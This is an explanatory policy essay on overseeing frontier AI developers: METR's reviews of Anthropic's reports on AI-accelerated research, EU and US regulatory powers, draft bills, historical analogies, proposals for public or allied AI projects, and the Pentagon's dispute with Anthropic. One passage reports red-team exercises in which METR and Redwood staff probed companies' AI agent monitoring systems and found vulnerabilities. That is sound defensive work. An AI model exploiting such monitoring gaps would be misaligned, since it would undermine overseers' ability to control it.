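METR was criticising Anthropic's reports well before its staff began working inside the company. One danger Anthropic tracks is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size and how its questions were asked. Much of the other evidence was unpublished, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, though METR had seen some of it through other work with the company.

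Anthropic's next report, released in August, still rated the risk as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) judged that rating less confident than before, partly because the models had become too capable for the company's best tests. Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

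On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation that drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it. In a separate review the same day, METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration.

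The estimates "not yet twice as fast" and "1.9 times" describe different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic estimated how much AI sped up its research, while METR measured how fast the models improved and thought that AI explained most, but not all, of the change. METR also had newer data, including scores from models that finished training after the August report. Staff who used the best internal model believed it made them about twelve times as productive, which suggests METR was right to be wary of surveys.

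The findings may have changed Anthropic's position. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The announcement might have come anyway, because Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had promised on the day of METR's report that the company would soon publish its own analysis.

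Readers have to take much of METR's report on trust. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it and so increase the danger METR was worried about. That fear is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's measurements as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors'.

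McCandlish also said that this investigation was separate from the new embedded team. The investigation is therefore good evidence for inviting investigators in, but it isn't yet evidence of what permanent access adds.

METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two smaller exercises in which its staff spent three weeks trying to get past a company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The first was at Anthropic in March, and the second was at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities both times. Voluntary access probably works best for problems like these, because a company wants to know about weaknesses in its defences and can usually fix them without delaying a product.

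### Regulators and testing institutes

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had the power to keep a model off the European market. Under the *AI Act* (2024), it can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current rate of sales. The law does not require proof that a disaster is imminent. But it applies to models placed on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may not be covered. The power is only four months old, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would call any power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

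California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives the state no power to block a release. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November, he relied on older laws against public nuisances and unfair competition (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). If he wins, the court could impose limits that SB 53 does not provide for, but only long after the break-in.

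Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been open about the incident and that California is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, California's subpoenas produced less information about the break-in than METR and Redwood Research got by invitation.

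Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, which makes it one of the few public bodies able to examine a frontier model in depth. But neither can force a company to hand over a model or delay its release.

The US government has stopped models by other means. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the standoff as ending when the administration lifted export controls on two of them. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and the government can impose them without an independent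 evaluator finding a model unsafe. The same administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon work in February. Since the government can already stop a model, the practical question in Washington is mainly what it should have to show first.

### Who could block a model, and on what grounds?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026). He based the proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body might later coordinate a slowdown if that seemed necessary. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous.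 Others pointed out that a review before release would miss models that a company uses only internally.

In October, the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out its terms.

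| Body or proposal | Could it block a model? | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (in force) | Yes, by a request backed by fines | That the step is necessary and appropriate under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | Does not apply |
| British and US testing institutes | No | Does not apply |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not at first | No standard set |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, if a federal judge agrees | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
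| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by order of the commerce secretary | A written finding of an imminent risk of similar size |

The two bills differ mainly in whether a model can stay in use during a dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgment and for 90 days at a time after a full finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use until the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to stop it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model in use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026).

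Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that such a drastic power needs a check against abuse, but not a standard so high that nobody can ever use it. He accepted that the threshold of 50 deaths probably needed revision and promised to rewrite the section that would override state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways but saw a case for caution, because a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse an emergency power. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi thought that Anthropic feared having rules enforced against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

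Anthropic's draft would prohibit any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, so it might have ruled out what the government did in June. Anthropic's experience that month supports reading the provision both as a way to protect the public from a vindictive administration and as a way to protect Anthropic from an inconvenient one.

Neither bill deals well with a danger that is serious but not imminent. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 5% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people over the next two years. On average that is more than 50 deaths, but an official might struggle to call the risk "present or impending", as the FRONTIER Act requires. Both bills may also be too slow for a fast-moving danger, because they give evaluators 72 hours to alert the government, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only a little over two days.

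Both bills would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That condition isn't enough. Factories in Gujarat could influence their auditors without putting such terms in the contract, because they could hire someone else the next year. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, adds some protection. It would require evaluators to hold a government licence, certify that they have no conflicts of interest, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, and certification did not prevent this problem in Gujarat, where the auditors were also certified.

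Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomes the bill because licensed evaluators would compete to improve their methods. But they would also compete for clients, and the easiest way to win one is to be lenient. Congress could remove that incentive by having the government assign evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. The assignment could hardly be as random as it was in Gujarat, because there are so few developers and so few groups able to test them, but the levy and the repeat tests would still be possible.

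The FRONTIER Act applies continuous outside assessment only to companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. That makes sense if the biggest spenders build the most dangerous models. But these thresholds leave out smaller developers, which have less to lose from an accident, although the emergency orders would apply to them.

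Congress has passed none of this, and all current bills lapse in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, to override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI that helps build AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have discussed another bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump opposes strong regulation and could veto either bill.

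### Boeing and delegated checks

Outside evaluators paid by developers would do most of the checking under these bills, and officials would step in when the evaluators reported a danger. American aviation goes further and lets manufacturers' own employees carry out many of the government's checks. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this delegation can fail even when the regulator has real power to ground aircraft.

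The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can enter service in the United States. But about 1,500 Boeing employees carried out checks on the FAA's behalf, overseen by a few dozen FAA staff, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The MAX's new MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software roughly four times as powerful during development, and important parts of the FAA did not know. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements, so airline pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

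The FAA depended on Boeing for its information, and AI regulators would depend on developers too. Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both try to reduce this dependence by giving evaluators access to staff and unredacted records, and Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft does this better. Such access would have helped at Boeing, where the people who had changed the software knew what it could do, but it would help less with an AI model whose own developers don't understand its behaviour.

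Regulatory capture was also a problem. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed, yet it let the aircraft keep flying. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did.

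Defenders of delegation can reply that the alternative is expensive. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more say over whom Boeing appoints and set penalties for managers who put pressure on those appointees. The FAA also eventually showed that it could stop the company by grounding the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion and gave every manufacturer a reason to avoid a similar grounding.

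Staffing an AI regulator would be much harder than funding one. Anthropic takes in $1.8 billion in about ten days, so a levy on developers could easily fund a regulator with a budget of that size. But the few people who can judge a frontier model can earn far more by building one. Even a single move can hurt, as Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board did. Private evaluators can hire faster than a government, which is a good reason to use them, but they recruit from the same small group, and some of their staff will later want jobs at the companies they examine.

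Critics also worry that companies will write safety documents without making their models safer. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily. The bill would partly address this by having the government set minimum requirements and licensed evaluators judge whether the framework is good enough. But a framework counts as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its model to cure cancer could justify a very large risk.

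In a second experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) had the regulator inspect a random set of factories about twice as often as usual. Average pollution hardly changed. Inspectors had already used their judgement to visit the factories they suspected most, and the extra visits seldom found violations bad enough to punish. An AI regulator with few experts might likewise do better to investigate the most worrying models than to read a report on every one.

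## Public and international projects as developers of AI

Oversight by regulators and outside evaluators leaves companies in charge of building AI. A more radical proposal is to give that work to governments or non-profit organisations. Supporters expect these developers to be in less of a hurry because they would have no sales to protect. But governments have their own reasons to want powerful AI quickly, and in 2026 the US government acted on some of them.

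### Who would decide, pay and be able to stop

The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would eventually run a similar project for AI. A government could also create such a project by nationalising existing companies.

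In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries share the cost of an aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds. Others want an international laboratory like CERN. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI*. The treaty is based on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and other countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all useful work more cheaply than people.

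In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) suggest turning the main AI laboratories into nonprofits with collective ownership. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or giving it to a body like CERN.

| Design | Who would decide | Who would pay | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The government | Taxpayers | The president, or Congress by cutting the budget |
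| Nationalisation | The government, as owner | Taxpayers, who would also have to compensate shareholders | The same people |
| Allied partnership | The US government, after consulting the others | Governments, companies and large investors | The US government; an ally could only withdraw |
| Laboratory like CERN | A council of member states | Member states | The council |
| Intelsat-style project | Members, with votes in proportion to their stakes | Member states and companies | The United States, or a group of founding members |
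| Nonprofit ownership | A board, or members who elect it | Customers, donors or the state | The board |

The Intelsat-style plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to win every ordinary decision alone. Releasing a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members, so any four founders could block it. But the draft treaty does not list starting a training run among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently start one alone, as long as it followed a safety policy that a two-thirds majority had approved. Every founder would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres, though Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this.

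Nationalisation looks least likely. Belfield points out that the government would have to pay the market price or face a long legal fight over expropriation. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their late-2026 valuations would cost about $2.85 trillion, and the government would still not own Google DeepMind.

### Belfield's seven criteria

Belfield ranks a company project, a national project and an allied project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

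| Criterion | What it means | Company | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders can't steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody uses a model before rigorous tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | Rivalry does not lead to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | The project does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
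| Not prone to misuse | The developer does not use AI to gain power over others | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria. Belfield does not add up the ranks, but if we do, the allied project has the lowest (best) total, 10, and the company and national projects tie at 16. The tie depends on counting both "non-adversarial" and "peaceful", which overlap a good deal. Counting only one of them would put the national project slightly ahead, with 13 to the company project's 14. The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle.

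Belfield's reasoning is weakest on safety and misuse. He expects an allied project to do well on both partly because several governments would take part, so no single leader could easily make a reckless decision. But he also expects the US government to make the final decisions, with its allies only notified or consulted. The allies could threaten to leave and take their money, energy and chip-making equipment with them, but he questions how credible that threat would be, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence. Without a credible threat, the allied project is much closer to a national one than the table suggests.

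An allied project could also turn into a national one. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. So people who campaign for an allied project, the first-ranked option, might end up with a national one, which Belfield ranks last on misuse.

The cost argument for involving governments is much weaker than it was in 2024. Belfield thought then that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing would mean "betting the company", which gave companies a reason to want governments as partners. Anthropic has since made commitments of about $895 billion without a government partner. The security argument has weakened less. Belfield noted that no AI company could reliably stop organised criminals from stealing its models, let alone a hostile state. A government could impose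 vetting, sealed rooms and a ban on personal phones, though he expects such rules to slow research and drive some staff away.

His partnership would limit rivalry between companies by eventually sending the most advanced chips first, or only, to the joint project. It would keep the profit motive, because he thinks companies will cooperate willingly only if they can still make money from AI.

### Taking profit out

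O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI companies can't make AI serve human values while the economy around them rewards endless growth. Competition rewards speed, and an AI trained to pursue growth might treat people as resources. They would have AI aim to meet everyone's basic needs within environmental limits rather than to maximize growth. They also propose caps on energy or computing power, and prefer tools that people control to agents that act by themselves.

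Their argument for changing who owns the laboratories rests mostly on general reasoning about incentives. They cite research suggesting that cooperatives and nonprofits are more likely than ordinary companies to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems, but this doesn't show that a nonprofit would test a dangerous model more carefully. They also don't explain how a nonprofit would pay for the computing power that frontier AI requires, the problem that led OpenAI to take investors' money.

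A state could fund AI development, but it might race for different reasons than a company would. O'Neill and colleagues support public ownership by quoting Aschenbrenner, who thought it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence. But he wanted the government to take charge largely so that the United States would beat China. A cap on computing power would limit such a race more directly than public ownership would, and it could apply to both public and private developers.

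### One project or several

Most of these designs would replace several Western developers with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that this would probably do more harm than good, because it would put too much power in one place.

Rival developers have the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. If one project had the only advanced models, outsiders would find it harder to discover that someone had secretly made those models loyal to one leader. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else, and it would probably work closely with the White House. In the extreme case, a small group could use AI to seize power permanently. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the related possibility that the first project to build AGI gets so far ahead that it becomes a world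 government in practice.

A single project could have checks and balances and let private companies adapt and sell its models, but the government could reverse those policies. Several competing developers are harder to get rid of, because each wants to survive.

The best argument for a single project is that it would end the race between Western companies, which is a major cause of carelessness in the race models. Forethought accepts this but thinks regulation could achieve part of it, and suspects that China would respond to a single American project by speeding up. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, also concedes that having many developers may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Forethought is itself divided, as its Intelsat proposal tentatively favours a joint monopoly, although the author later became less sure of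 this.

Staff would also have less power to restrain a single project. A researcher who objected could no longer threaten to join a rival, and if the work were classified, anyone who went to a reporter could face prosecution. Belfield adds that secrecy helped cause Cold War panics, such as the American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, because few people could check the claims. He suggests protecting whistleblowers and giving Congress and the courts strong oversight powers.

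### Atomic power, the space shuttle and CERN

The United States once put a single public body in charge of both developing and policing a dangerous technology. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and license the reactors, and the two jobs conflicted. In 1965 scientists updating an earlier study for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the work until 1973. At public hearings in 1972, some of its researchers testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling.

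The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new body. A government department that both built and certified AI would have the same conflict. Separating the two jobs would help, though regulators have often been lenient with public bodies.

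A public body can compromise on safety even without shareholders, as NASA did with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that NASA's plan to reach 24 flights a year had put the whole programme under strain. Profit played some part, since Thiokol had a valuable contract to protect, but the pressure to launch came from NASA.

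*Columbia* was lost in 2003, again with seven people. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch, and managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. NASA was trying to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories, and recommended an independent technical authority with its own budget. Two disasters in 135 flights can't show that a company would have done better, but they show that deadlines and pride can do some of the same damage as a sales target.

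CERN has a much better record, though at a different kind of work. Its member states have one vote each on its council and pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. In September 2008, nine days after CERN first sent beams around its largest particle collider, an electrical fault badly damaged the machine. CERN spent 14 months on repairs and then ran it at half its designed energy for two years, even though an American laboratory was also searching for the Higgs boson. CERN still found the particle in 2012.

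CERN could take its time searching for the Higgs boson because the particle had no commercial or military use. Belfield rejects CERN as a model for frontier AI because countries that fear each other would not share a technology with so many military uses. The model better suits shared computing for universities, or research into testing and controlling AI, where every country gains if the results spread. Even CERN relied mostly on in-house physicists to assess safety when some people feared that its collider might create dangerous black holes, although a committee with outside scientists reviewed their work.

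International projects can also be very slow. ITER, a fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France, was originally due to start operating in 2016 and is now due to begin research in 2034. At that pace, private companies would overtake a joint AI project unless governments stopped them. This is why the Intelsat-style treaty would require members to ban large training runs outside the project.

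### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let them do much that other customers could not, including offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

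Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies essential to national defence, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

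Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

The government had serious reasons for wanting control. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a supplier, and a company allowed to veto lawful military operations could do so for worse reasons than Amodei's. Commanders also need to know that a system will work in the middle of an operation, as Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon,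 though the Pentagon may have cared more about the precedent.

Two courts came to different conclusions. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge noted that the government had justified its action with only a four-page memo, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Days before declaring Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had also considered treating it as essential to national security.

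On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. This law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, whereas the one the California judge applied requires a risk of sabotage by "an adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build new limits into Claude.

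The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The California court set aside the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, while the appeals court let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The courts also considered different dangers. The California judge stressed that Anthropic can't change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but Anthropic can train the next version differently. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because the appeals court found that Hegseth had not broken any constitutional limit.

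In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Seventeen former national security officials also want a rehearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban.

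If the government had owned Anthropic, their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons might never have become public. Staff could have objected to their superiors, but a government laboratory generally can't sue its own department. As a private company, Anthropic could sue, and its lawsuits put the government's reasons before judges. Congress could settle the matter more fairly than either side by setting limits that bind every developer, public or private.

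### The request to pause cryptography research

The government's interests also differed from the companies' over codebreaking. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The NSA wanted a small team working with the agency to do any further research. The companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies had told the government first.

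The NSA had a good reason for its December request. It helps protect the most sensitive American networks, which need time to switch to newer codes, and every further discovery could leak or help someone else find the same flaw. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit when a weakness stays secret. In 2014 the US standards body withdrew its support for a method of generating random numbers after reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. There is no public evidence that codebreaking motivated the December request.

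The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and promised more safeguards. They also withheld the details and restricted access to the findings. They had an interest in avoiding a pause, which would have stopped research that shows off their models. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

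With a national project, the government could have ordered the pause and classified the findings. That might have hidden the weaknesses from attackers for longer, but banks, hospitals and other governments might not have known they needed to replace their codes sooner.
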